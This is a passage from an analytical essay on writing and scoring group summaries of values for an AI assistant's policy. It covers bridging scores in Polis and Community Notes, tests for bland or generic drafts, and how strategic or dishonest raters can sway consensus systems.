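Notes about scams, frauds and impersonation reached 39%, presumably because no political camp wants to defend scammers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system, by design, moderates polarizing content too little. The percentages alone don't prove that good notes failed, since people may write worse notes during an election campaign.

Accurate notes did fail in one case from June 2026. After the mayoral primary in Los Angeles, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated the other leading candidates a minute before it updated Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates he had received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck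 the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim. Fifty-one of the notes correctly refuted it, but none of the 60 reached "helpful" status. The notes had plenty of ratings, and a tracking tool that separates notes with too few ratings from notes whose raters disagree classed nearly all of them as having no consensus.

Bridging is likely to pass the fewest texts on the questions where a neutral summary is hardest to write. Summaries may still pass more often than notes there. A published note marks a post as misleading, which usually helps one side on a partisan topic, while a summary like draft D can leave the dispute open.

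### Finding the camps

Polis and Community Notes both infer people's allegiances from how they vote or rate, so nobody has to decide in advance whether party, age or profession matters. This works well for large and familiar divisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the scale that Community Notes infers from ratings with people's political positions in 13 countries, which they estimated from the members of parliament people follow on X. In every country, the scale matched the main political divide. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the scale's zero point, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

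Smaller divisions can disappear. In the original group of twenty, suppose the software puts the four who would ask first in one camp with the seven who would wait for a request, because both oppose the other nine, who would give the odds unasked. A draft that the nine and the seven all accept, and the four all reject, gets these scores:

| Camps | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two (9 and 11) | 10/11 × 8/13 | 0.56 |
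| Three (9, 7 and 4) | 10/11 × 8/9 × 1/6 | 0.13 |

The votes are the same in both rows. When people are grouped into two camps, the draft looks like a moderate success, and the four people it fails appear only as dissenters in a camp that mostly accepts it. Bridging then has the same problem within that camp that majority-only acceptance has across the whole group.

Several features of Polis make this more likely for small camps. Its map has only two dimensions, so it can leave out a disagreement that affects few people or few statements. It sorts people into at most five camps. The analysis also excludes anyone who casts fewer than seven votes, and people who find no statements about their concerns may be the first to stop voting.

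Polis also favours popular statements when choosing what to show people next. The weight it gives a statement rises with the square of the overall share who agree, so other things being equal, a statement with 20% agreement gets a sixteenth of the weight of one with 80%. Polis partly offsets this by giving extra weight to new statements and to those that help place people on the map.

Community Notes has only one scale. If a group disagrees with everyone else about something unrelated to the main political divide, a note doesn't need that group's approval. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research suggesting that the system may perform worse on topics with more than one dimension of polarization. Truong and colleagues describe how X also filters out raters whose ratings consistently differ from the final decisions. This removes careless and hostile raters, but it could also remove a small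 group whose values are unusual.

The organizer of a consultation can sort contributors by their original answers instead of relying on clustering, and let them correct the result. It also helps to check whether groups with a particular stake in the question, such as patients, relatives and clinicians, accept the summary. If several people reject a draft for the same reason, the organizer should consider whether they form a camp, even if the software put them in different clusters.

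The organizer should choose these groupings before seeing any ratings, because a search through enough small groups will nearly always find an unhappy one. Suppose each contributor has an 80% chance of accepting a draft, regardless of group. A group of four will contain at least two refusals about 18% of the time. With ten separate groups of four, there is about an 86% chance that at least one group will have that many refusals. A pattern found only afterwards is a reason to ask those contributors more questions, and they may well confirm it.

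### Whether small camps get a veto

Bridging can give a few people a lot of power. If 996 people in one camp accept a draft and the four in the other reject it, the draft's Polis score is 0.17, compared with 0.83 if the four also accepted it. DiResta warns that party-line disagreement on Community Notes can block a basic fact-check.

The objection is strong for factual claims. County records settled how many votes Pratt had received, but because the raters did not agree, a false claim seen by millions of readers went uncorrected.

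A summary of values is different, because the four are the best judges of whether it states their view correctly. If they say it doesn't, the other 996 have no good basis for overruling them. Their refusal to endorse the text also does the others little harm. The organizer can't claim that every camp accepted it, but can still publish it with each camp's figures, and the developer can still make a decision.

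This reply covers only whether a camp accepts the description of its own view. If the four accept the sentence about themselves but reject the draft because it makes the majority's argument sound too reasonable, they have no special authority over how that argument is described. The organizer should compare the description with what the majority wrote, and correct it only if it is inaccurate or gives the majority's view an unfair advantage. So a camp should have something close to a veto over the description of its own view, but only a right to object to the rest. Scoring the two questions separately makes this possible. Camps may also refuse a fair description to gain leverage, which calls for other safeguards.

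Requiring less agreement would let more texts pass, but passing would be weaker evidence that opposing camps accept the text. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of Community Notes data, reports that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, and attributes this to their collaborative and transparent design. It also reports that the same features limit how well the system handles polarizing content. DiResta supports Community Notes as a complement to professional fact-checking.

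The Polis formula already limits the power of very small camps. When a camp of *n* people switches from unanimous acceptance to unanimous rejection, it divides the score by *n* + 1. A camp of one can halve the score, a camp of four can cut it to a fifth, and a camp of a hundred can cut it to about 1%. If the organizer thinks four people in a thousand still have too much influence, an alternative is the proportional veto, which requires more of smaller groups.

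## How to tell whether a summary is accepted because it says little

Draft V, which asks the assistant to handle survival odds "honestly and with sensitivity to each patient's needs", had the highest average rating, the highest minimum rating and the highest Polis score in the group of ten. Any rule that rewards acceptance tends to favour a vague text like this, because every specific claim gives someone a reason to reject the summary.

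Suppose each contributor has a 5% chance of objecting to any given claim, and rejects a draft if she objects to anything in it. On average, 95% of contributors would accept a draft with one claim, but only 60% would accept a draft with ten. Unanimous acceptance is harder to get. All ten members of a group would accept a one-claim draft 60% of the time and a three-claim draft 21% of the time. In a group of a hundred, everyone would accept a one-claim draft less than 1% of the time. So a writer can raise acceptance by deleting claims, and in a large group there may be almost nothing that everyone accepts.

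Bridging rules add to the pressure to say little. For example, two large camps of equal size might each favor a different claim, which 90% of that camp and 60% of the other accept, with people judging the claims independently. A draft with only one of the claims gets 75% acceptance overall and a Polis score of 0.54. A draft with both gets 54% acceptance in each camp and a Polis score of 0.29. Adding the second claim lowers overall acceptance by a little over a quarter but the Polis score by almost half, even though the longer draft includes the claim each camp favors.

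*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper on dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, reports that diverse groups typically agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones. Measures of agreement across groups may therefore favour statements too vague to be useful, for example as the basis for a peace agreement. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) reports that seeking consensus in expert panels can also remove the conditions and caveats that made the experts' judgment useful. This loss may be greater in mixed panels.

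Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that their own system, the Habermas Machine, might produce short, bland statements with little substance if organizers simply extended it to large groups and optimized for endorsement. They report that its statements for small groups were informative, but in those groups it never had to combine more than five opinions.

One proposal for larger groups is to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of tables, then among the clusters. This would make the process easier to check, but each stage could lose more detail. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) compared ways of summarizing reviews and found that two methods that relied on repeated summarization produced generic text because they had to reconcile disparate opinions. Newer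 models may lose less detail, but they would still be pushed toward generic text if organizers selected their drafts by endorsement.

Deleting claims does not always make a summary more acceptable. A contributor who answers the own-view question can reject a draft because it omits her main point, whereas the agreement question gives her no reason to. Adding a condition can also make a claim acceptable. For example, someone who opposes volunteering survival odds might accept doing so "unless the user has asked not to hear them". Two claims that would each be rejected alone may also be accepted together if each side gets something it wants. The pressure towards blandness is therefore strong but can be resisted, and an organizer needs ways to check whether a particular draft gains acceptance by saying little.

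### An experiment that paid for support

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) describe a small experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oxford. They asked 44 university students to write policies that as many people as possible would support, one on the minimum wage and one on whether companies should prefer domestic to foreign applicants. The students received $10, and those whose proposals won the most support received a $50 bonus.

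GPT-4.1 estimated the support from transcripts of interviews that an AI system had conducted with 90 people in the United States about both topics. For each interviewee, it predicted on a scale from 0 to 100 how much that person would support a student's text. Students could revise as often as they liked and see the new estimates each time. About half of them could also open a profile of each interviewee, with a summary and a recording that explained the predicted view. The control group saw only the distribution of predicted support.

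Predicted support rose from about 50% to roughly 70 to 75% in both groups. Ravi and colleagues also scored the quality of the statements from 0 to 1, and the students with profiles did better, at 0.46 against 0.35 (p = 0.053, just short of the usual threshold for significance). So the control group apparently reached about the same predicted support with worse statements.

Interviews with 12 of the students suggest how a text becomes bland. According to Ravi and colleagues, control participants tried to sound neutral by "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". One reported trying to "convolute the statement" more than to consider points of view. A student who did have the profiles concluded instead that "the less you say, it seems better". A bland text may therefore be short or long, so a word count won't detect it.

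The experiment is weaker evidence about vagueness than these remarks suggest. The quality score combines several measures, and only the frequency with which statements acknowledged competing concerns differed reliably between the groups (0.59 against 0.31). Specificity was almost the same, at 1.68 and 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 3. Access to profiles made students more likely to mention other people's concerns, but we can't say that it made their proposals more concrete. All the students were competing for the bonus, so the study does not show how they would have written without it.

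Another limitation is that a model simulated the interviewees' support. Its predictions matched 82% of the positions that interviewees had stated on the two original questions, but nobody asked the interviewees about the students' revised texts. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and said the model "acted like it never existed". If real people would have responded to the subsidy, the model rewarded students too little for being specific. A model whose predictions don't reflect details that matter to people could push writers towards blandness even where real contributors would not. The study included only 44 students, so the results need replication before anyone relies on them.

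### Why people accept descriptions that would fit anyone

Psychologists have long studied this kind of acceptance. In the classic demonstration, described in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their interests and hopes. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

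The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. They also marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of them on average.

Only two students accepted every statement, so at least fourteen of the sixteen who gave the sketch a perfect score had not accepted all of it. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of individual statements. This is a good reason to ask contributors which words in a summary are wrong, but it doesn't solve the problem of blandness. Thirty-eight of the 39 students said they tended to be self-critical, and presumably most of them were right. Checking a text statement by statement will find the false statements but miss the generic ones, because those are true.

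Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of later experiments, argue that people accept many such statements because the statements fit and because people have nothing to compare them with, rather than because people are gullible. The same could be true of draft V. All ten contributors do want honesty and sensitivity, so they are right to accept it. But the developer would be wrong to take their acceptance as evidence that V identifies what divides them.

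Several findings in the review are useful for anyone testing a summary:

- People can often tell that a description is generic if someone asks. In one study students rated a general sketch as accurate, but when asked whether it described them as a unique person, they said it did not. Indirect questions worked less well, since people tended to rate the sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general.
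- In most of the studies that tested it, people rated the same description as more accurate when the researchers said it was written specifically for them.
- People accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. Bland summaries are usually flattering too, because few people object to hearing that they value honesty.
- Clients' praise can reward clinicians more for vague interpretations than for accurate, specific ones. A model trained on endorsements could learn the same lesson.

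The analogy with summaries is limited because Forer's students thought an expert had analysed them individually, while contributors know that a summary covers a group. Contributors can also check the draft against their own written answers, a standard the students lacked. An organizer can help by asking them, "Could this summary equally well describe a group with quite different views?"

### Scoring how specific a draft is

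Contributors don't have to do all the work, because someone can check the text itself. Ravi and colleagues scored their students' statements with this rubric:

| Score | Specificity | Justification | Acknowledging other perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No policy content, so anyone could agree | No reason | One-sided |
| 1 | A direction ("raise the minimum wage") | A vague benefit | Mentions or accommodates competing concerns |
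| 2 | At least one number, threshold or condition | A clear link from a reason to the conclusion | |
| 3 | Several concrete details, often linked, such as a wage, a tax to fund it and help for small firms | | |

A separate validity score is 0 for nonsense and 1 for anything made in good faith. The total is

quality = validity × (specificity/3 + justification/2 + perspectives) / 3

so the three scores have equal weight and the result lies between 0 and 1.

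The rubric needs one change before it can score summaries. Draft D reports two positions but proposes nothing, so a literal reading would give it 0 for specificity. It makes more sense to score the positions that a summary reports. On that basis, the drafts might score as follows (M, the majority's draft, gives only the case for volunteering the odds):

| Draft | Specificity | Justification | Perspectives | Quality |
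|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 |

A generous scorer could give V a point for perspectives because it mentions "each patient's needs", which would raise its quality to 0.33. The organizer should therefore look at specificity by itself as well as at the total. A draft with a high specificity score can still be inaccurate, for example if it reports an exact threshold that nobody proposed.

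Ravi and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to apply the rubric. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human coders, and kappa for specificity was 0.90 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But this check used only 12 statements, and the coders had refined the rubric on those same statements. Scores also depend on the topic. Students with profiles averaged 68 out of 100 for specificity on the minimum wage and 44 on hiring, perhaps because it is easy to state a wage policy as a number. Organizers should therefore compare drafts on the same question rather than set one pass mark for all questions.

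Simpler automatic measures are less suited to values. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) scores texts for concreteness with a list of about 40,000 words, rated by people for how tangible their meanings are. A summary about a right not to know would score low on this measure however precise it was, while one about hospital beds would score high. The paper also measures the density of ideas by counting verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions per ten words. By a hand count, V has about 3.6 and M about 3.2, even though only M takes a position.

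A minimum length is even easier to satisfy. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) sets a minimum of 8 or 10 words, depending on the dataset, and V has 14. The paper's instructions to the language model are more useful because they require a single clear stance and a very high level of detail. They suit a slate, where other statements can represent everyone else, but they would rule out D, which has to report two stances.

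### Counting the claims that someone would deny

The organizer of a small consultation can use a simpler test that needs no scoring scale. They list the positions and reasons in the draft and, for each one, check the original answers to see whether anyone in the group would deny it.

V contains two claims, that the assistant should be honest and that it should be sensitive. None of the ten contributors would deny either, so V's count is zero. Four would deny M's central claim, that the assistant should volunteer the odds. D contains both that claim and the opposing claim, which the other six would deny.

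All ten people could agree with the sentence "six of us want the assistant to volunteer the odds", since it is a correct report. If the organizer counted such sentences, D would score zero, like V. The organizer should instead count the positions being reported, because the developer can see from them where people differ.

A count of zero is a warning, but it can also occur when the whole group agrees on something specific. If all ten had written that the assistant must never guess at survival odds without a diagnosis, none of them would deny a summary that said so. To check for this, the organizer can ask whether people outside the group would deny the claim. Some developers might well deny this one because they want their assistant to guess, but nobody would deny a claim that it shouldn't be dishonest and insensitive.

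No one should try to maximize the count either. A writer could raise it by inventing disagreements or by giving a whole paragraph to one person's eccentric remark, so every claim still has to match something a contributor wrote.

### Leaving a contributor's opinion out

A summary of a group should depend on what its members said. To check this, the organizer can remove one contributor's answer, redraft the summary the same way and see what changes.

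Bakker and colleagues left opinions out of some drafts to test whether their model was merely writing statements that people like in general. Agreement among the omitted contributors fell by 0.47 points (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Quality ratings fell by only 0.10 points (−0.05 to 0.25), so they may not have fallen at all.

If the drafts had been purely generic, leaving a contributor out should have made no difference to their agreement either. The result therefore suggests that the drafts weren't completely generic, and the quality ratings make it unlikely that omitted contributors were just harsher judges. But we can't tell from it how much of the remaining agreement was specific to the group. A half-point difference could come from mostly generic texts with one tailored clause. It could also come from very specific texts, because in about half the rounds everyone had started on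 the same side of the question, so an omitted contributor would often find her view in someone else's words.

The main difficulty in practice is that people's answers overlap. If the organizer of the twenty-person consultation removes only the widower's answer, the new draft may be identical because six other people also want the assistant to wait for a request. Removing everyone who holds a view is more informative. If the organizer removes the answers of all four people who want the assistant to ask first and the summary stays the same, it did not depend on them, and those four should doubt that it represents them.

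Language models also give different outputs for the same prompt, so the organizer should produce several drafts with the camp's answers and several without, to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the answers. The four can then rate one of each kind without knowing which is which. A person who writes summaries by hand can't forget answers she has already read, so someone else would have to write the version without them.

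### The swap test

Another way to detect a generic summary is the swap test. The organizer shows each draft to its contributors and to an unrelated group, asks both how well it represents their views, and calculates the difference between their acceptance rates.

Suppose the other group consists of ten people from a separate consultation on the same question, most of whom want the assistant to ask before giving survival odds. The results might be:

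| Draft | Contributors who accept it | Outsiders who accept it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 points |
| D | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50 points |

V has the higher acceptance rate, but people whose views it wasn't meant to cover accept it almost as often. Two contributors reject D, but most of its acceptance depends on this group's views.

Researchers who summarize reviews use a published measure with the same logic. In *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* (2024), a summary's *prevalence* reflects how many of the original reviews support its sentences, and its *genericness* reflects how many summaries of other products or places support them. A language model judges the support. The final score is

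prevalence − α × genericness

with α set to 0.5. On one set of reviews, a system called CopyCat had the highest prevalence of all, 48.3, but its genericness was 70.9. Its final score was 12.9, barely better than the 11.8 for a review picked at random. The best system had slightly lower prevalence (44.0), much lower genericness (28.8) and a score of 29.6. Summaries written by people had a genericness of 50.2, so blandness is not peculiar to machines.

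The swap test's margin is the same formula with α set to 1. With α at 0.5, V would score 55 and D 65, and V would win if α were below one third. Someone has to decide how much to penalize a text for suiting outsiders, and should do so before seeing the results.

The margin is easy to misread with only ten people per group. If everyone in both groups had the same 55% chance of accepting D, chance alone would produce a gap of 30 points or more about a quarter of the time, and a gap of 50 points or more about 4% of the time. The choice of outsiders matters even more. If the other group held the same views in the same proportions, D would fit it well and the margin would be small even though D is specific. Using several comparison groups, including at least one known to think differently, is safer.

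Labeling a draft with the group it summarizes can also distort the comparison. People rate a description higher when they believe it is about them, so contributors who know that a draft summarizes their group may accept it more readily than outsiders would, even if it is generic. Neither group should be told whose views the draft summarizes.

A summary can have a large margin and still be unfair. If two of the outsiders accepted M, its margin would be 40 points, four times V's, even though all four people who favor patient choice reject it. The organizer should therefore apply the swap test only to drafts that enough people in each camp accept. Writers who know about the test could also widen the margin by adding trivial details, such as the name of the town where the group met. Outsiders would reject the text because of those details, and the developer would learn nothing more about anyone's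 values.

### When people agree on very little

A defender of V could reply that it says little because the group agrees on little. If ten people share only a general wish for honesty and sensitivity, adding detail to a summary of their common ground would misrepresent them. This is a good reply, and the tests above can't refute it, because an accurate summary of such limited agreement would also get a low specificity score and a small margin.

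The reply defends V only as a statement of common ground. As a summary of what the ten people think, V leaves out the question they disagree about and both sides' reasons, though their original answers include them. A fuller version might read: "We all want honesty and sensitivity. We do not agree on whether the assistant should give survival odds unasked." This is nearly as short as V, and a developer who reads it knows the dispute is still open.

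The organizer can test whether the agreement really ends there by adding a claim, such as "The assistant should never give survival odds to a user who has said she does not want them." If nine of the ten accept the longer draft, V said less than it could have, and the writer can try another addition. If acceptance falls to six or four and the split follows the camps, the new claim goes beyond what the camps agree on. Additions should come from the contributors' own answers, with some from each camp, because the writer may not think of the compromise that people would accept.

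Asking contributors what they think they have accepted also helps. Ravi and colleagues point out that many people may support a policy for incompatible reasons, and some of the psychologists Dickson and Kelly review think people accept vague statements by reading their own meaning into them. The organizer can describe a case and ask everyone what the draft implies: "A seriously ill user asks about side effects and does not mention survival. According to this text, should the assistant give her the odds?"

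If all ten say the text leaves the matter open, V may be an accurate record of limited agreement. If the six for candour say yes, because honesty requires it, and the four for patient choice say no, because sensitivity forbids it, they have accepted the same words but read them in opposite ways. V's 100% acceptance rate would then hide a disagreement that the developer needs to know about.

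## How to detect and limit strategic endorsement

If the ten contributors read draft V in opposite ways, their acceptance misleads the developer, but each of them has answered honestly. An endorsement can also mislead because the contributor doesn't mean it. Strategic endorsement takes several forms:

- A contributor rejects a summary she thinks is accurate, hoping that a version she likes better will replace it.
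- She accepts a summary she knows is slanted, because the slant helps her side.
- She overstates how strongly she feels, for example by rating a tolerable draft 1 out of 7.
- She writes an extreme opinion, or a critique she doesn't believe, to pull the draft towards her side.

Someone who says "this is accurate, but I would like more space for my view" is bargaining openly rather than doing any of these. The organizer can record both her judgment that the summary is accurate and her request for more space.

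### How one false answer can change the winner

Suppose the organizer has thrown out V as too vague, and the group of ten is choosing between D, which reports the size and reasons of each camp, and a new draft:

> E. Some of us want the assistant to volunteer survival odds. Four of us want it to let patients choose, because people have a right not to know, and nobody can forget a number once they have heard it.

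E leans towards the smaller camp. It gives that camp's reasons at length and leaves out both the number and the reasons of the six who want candour. All four people for patient choice accept it, and so do three of the six. The organizer scores the drafts by the cross-camp product that Polis uses:

| | Six for candour | Four for patient choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, honest answers | 5 accept | 3 accept | 6/8 × 4/6 = 0.50 |
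| E, honest answers | 3 accept | 4 accept | 4/8 × 5/6 = 0.42 |
| D, after one false rejection | 5 accept | 2 accept | 6/8 × 3/6 = 0.375 |

D should win. But one of the three patient-choice supporters who accept D prefers E, so she says that D does not represent her. D's score falls to 0.375 and E wins. The organizer will also wrongly report that half of the smaller camp rejects D.

She has this much influence because her camp is small. Her refusal takes a quarter off D's score, while a refusal from the larger camp would take off only a sixth. The rule that protects a small camp from being outvoted also gives each member's false answer more weight. In a group split 600 to 400 with the same acceptance rates, one false rejection would change almost nothing. Changing the result would take false rejections from 61 of the 300 patient-choice supporters who accept D, so someone would probably have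 to organize them.

The larger camp can also answer strategically. If one of the three people for candour who accept E falsely rejects it, E's score falls to 0.31 and D wins again. If everyone answers strategically, all six reject E and all four reject D. D still wins, by 0.125 to 0.10, but the record is now misleading. A developer who reads that none of the four accepted D will conclude that it represents only the majority, when three of the four think it represents them too.

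Lying can also backfire. Suppose the organizer will publish a summary only if more than half of each camp accepts it. With honest answers, D passes and E fails. If the contributor falsely rejects D, exactly half of the smaller camp accepts it, so D fails too and she loses a summary she was content with.

### What the impossibility theorems imply

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any fixed rule for choosing one winner from people's rankings will sometimes give a voter a reason to misstate her ranking, if at least three candidates can win and no single voter decides the result. The Schulze elections in the Habermas Machine meet these conditions, so people can sometimes gain by ranking the drafts dishonestly, and switching to another ranked method would not change that.

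The theorem does not show how often a voter can gain by voting dishonestly, or how easily the voter could recognize the opportunity. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, studied this by training more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and some information about the other votes, such as how many first choices each candidate had. It was trained to find the ranking that would get that voter the best result, whether or not the ranking was honest.

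The networks easily learned to exploit the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their position in each ranking. They had much less success against instant runoff, although a voter who knew every other ballot could exploit it quite profitably. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. Like the Schulze method, both always elect the candidate who beats each of the others head to head, if there is one. Holliday and colleagues did not test Schulze, but its winner is always one of the Split Cycle winners, so it may be similarly resistant. The voters' preferences came from mathematical models, and only one voter in each election voted strategically, so these results don't cover a camp that acts together.

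The theorem also doesn't cover a yes-or-no vote on a single draft with a fixed pass mark, because there are only two possible outcomes. Someone who wants the draft to pass can do no better than say yes. Voting theorists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can get an outcome she prefers by misreporting her preferences. But the endorsement criterion depends on whether the text represents her, which is a different matter from whether she wants it to pass. One of the six who wants the one-sided draft M to pass will call it fair to everyone, and no strategyproof rule would discourage him. Such a rule would reveal which text he wants, but the organizer needs to know which text he thinks is fair.

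Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, notes that counting approvals is strategyproof when there is a single winner. This assumes that voters care only whether they approve of the winner. On the same assumption, nobody could gain by lying under the cross-camp product if the organizer fixes the camps in advance, because accepting a draft can only raise that draft's score. The assumption fails for the contributor in the example, who accepts both D and E but prefers E. If software infers the camps from votes, as in Polis, a vote can also change who belongs to which camp, so the guarantee no longer holds even under this assumption.

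Peters's main result is a proof that no approval-based rule for choosing a slate of three or more statements can be both proportional and strategyproof, even under weak definitions of both. Roughly, proportional means that if a third of the contributors approve the same single statement and nobody else approves it, a slate of three must include it. Strategyproof means only that nobody can gain by hiding some of their approvals.

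Peters gives an example with five voters that translates easily into statements. All five approve "never lie about survival odds" and "never guess the odds without a diagnosis". Three also approve "volunteer the odds", and two also approve "wait for a request". A well-known proportional rule counts 1 for a contributor's first approved statement on the slate, 1/2 for her second and 1/3 for her third, and picks the slate with the highest total:

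| Slate | Honest total | Total after one person hides two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie, never guess, volunteer | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| Never lie, never guess, wait | 8.17 | 7.33 |

One of the two people who want the assistant to wait claims to approve only "wait for a request". The rule then treats her as someone who approves nothing on the slate, and replaces "volunteer the odds" with "wait for a request". She gets all three statements she likes by hiding that she agrees with the two popular ones. A reader of the published approvals would then underestimate how much the group agrees on.

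This result has little bearing on a single summary. It also assumes that the number of voters is a multiple of the number of places, and Peters's computer search found rules that satisfy both requirements in some small cases where it isn't. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) proves a related impossibility for voters who approve whole parties, then considers a weaker requirement that nobody left without any party she approves could have gained by lying. Most common rules fail even this requirement, but Chamberlin–Courant approval voting, which tries to give as many people as possible at least one winner they approve, meets it. An organizer who adapted that rule to slates could aim to give the same assurance to contributors left with nothing they approve.

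*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) reports that Martin Lackner and Piotr Skowron compared voting rules by the share of simulated elections in which somebody could gain by misreporting their preferences. Rules that give small groups more than a proportional share were the most vulnerable. This fits the example with draft E, where the extra protection for the four also gave one of them more power to mislead.

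### Exaggeration, misordering and slanted opinions

Averaging the ratings rewards exaggeration. D's average rating was 5.1. Suppose the six people who favour candour give E three 5s and three 2s, and the other four each give it a 7, for an average of 4.9. One of those four can make E win by giving D a 3 instead of the 6 she thinks it deserves, which lowers D's average to 4.8.

She cannot do this with a ranking. If all six prefer D, even slightly, D beats E by 6 to 4 however much the other four dislike D. She has already put E first, and a ranking doesn't record how strongly she prefers it. This is why Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings to added scores.

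But rankings still let people put the drafts in a false order. Go back to the case with twenty contributors in which the preferences formed a circle:

| Contributors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Tell | Ask | Request |
| 7 | Request | Tell | Ask |
| 4 | Ask | Request | Tell |

The Schulze method elects Tell, which the four voters rank last. If they pretend to prefer Request to Ask, their real first choice, then Request beats both Tell and Ask by 11 to 9 and wins, which gives them their second choice instead of their last.

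Tessler and colleagues note that strategic voting can sometimes help build coalitions and consensus, and this might be an example, since the four gave up a draft that couldn't win to support one that more people can accept. That may be an acceptable way to reach a decision, but it makes the ballots a misleading record of what people think, because a reader would conclude that nobody's first choice was Ask.

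Rankings are even less effective against slanted opinions. The Habermas Machine uses contributors' opinions both to write drafts and to select which ones contributors see, so an extreme opinion may influence both steps. Critiques gave minorities more weight in the revised drafts, and someone could gain weight in the same way by objecting dishonestly. Exaggerating does have a drawback, though. If the four all write that doctors who volunteer survival odds should lose their licences, a faithful summary will report that view as theirs.

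### What Community Notes shows about dishonest raters

Community Notes has many motivated users, and X publishes its code and data, so researchers have been able to study its weaknesses closely.

Truong and colleagues ran some simulations with honest raters and others in which a minority deliberately marked down helpful notes. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed in the same uneven way as real ratings on X.

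In one set of simulations, the dishonest raters acted independently and marked down any helpful note. When about 12% of all raters did this consistently, every note the algorithm published was unhelpful. In another set, they marked down only the helpful notes with a particular slant. Fewer of the targeted notes were published once about 5% of raters took part, and at about 20% none were published. Notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. Blocking 90% of the targeted notes required 5% to 19% of all raters to be dishonest, depending on how polarized the raters were and whether they favoured notes from one side when choosing what to rate.

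X tries to prevent dishonest rating by filtering out people unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the final decisions. The filter worked well when dishonest raters were a noticeable but small minority. At about 12%, they had shifted the decisions so far that their own ratings matched, and the filter stopped catching them. This makes it a poor choice for a consultation, because it could miss a large dishonest faction and still exclude a small honest group.

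These simulations show what a given number of dishonest raters could do, but not how many there are. The simulated raters also knew exactly which notes deserved publication, and real raters often wouldn't know that. The percentages don't transfer to small groups, because one person in a group of ten is already 10% of the raters, and one person was enough in the example with draft E.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a few coordinated accounts could get a poor note published by appearing to come from opposing sides. Using real ratings up to January 2025, they calculated the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift each recent note over the publication threshold. Fewer than ten would have been enough for up to 10.7% of the notes that had at least ten ratings and a score below the median. That figure assumes the accounts can take any position on the algorithm's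 scale of viewpoints. It was 7.0% when limited to the positions that the researchers' simulated accounts reached. None of the notes with scores low enough to count as "not helpful" could be lifted over the threshold with so few extra ratings.

They also found that an extra "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, which they call arguably undesirable. This cannot happen with the cross-camp product if the camps are fixed, because another refusal always lowers a draft's score.

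To see which defences would help most, Selvam and colleagues modelled the cost of manipulating one note:

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

- c_m is the one-time cost of a model that predicts how the algorithm will score notes, which is close to zero.
- n_v is the number of extra ratings needed.
- n_a is the number of accounts needed for each rating, normally one.
- c_a is the cost of an account, about $3 a month for a verified phone number.
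- c_v is the cost of casting a rating, about five cents of someone's time.

With ten ratings, the total cost is $30.50, including $30 for accounts. The estimate covers only the core of the algorithm. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, recalculates scores without its most active raters, and requires a minimum number of favourable ratings from each side. A published note also attracts new raters, who may soon vote it back down if it is poor.

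Each defence has a drawback. Stricter identity checks make accounts more expensive but also exclude some honest people. A higher threshold requires more ratings but delays good notes. Keeping the data secret would make scores harder to predict but would also prevent outside research like this.

Selvam and colleagues found random sampling more promising. If only a random 1% of accounts could rate a given note, a manipulator would need a hundred times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000. X has introduced a version of this in which anyone can still rate any note, but the system calculates a second score from only the ratings it requested, for example through notifications. If the two scores differ too much, X does not publish the note.

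Fake accounts are a small risk when the organizer invites a known list of people. The risk is larger in an open consultation on a platform like Polis, and Ovadya and Thorburn expect adversaries to use fake accounts against bridging systems in general. In either case, the organizer can count how many answers it would take to change the result. In the example, one false rejection from the smaller camp reverses D's lead, while in the group of 600 and 400 it takes 61. The number takes a few minutes to calculate and is worth publishing beside the scores. If it is one or two, the organizer should say that the drafts were practically level.

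### How much strategic answering to expect

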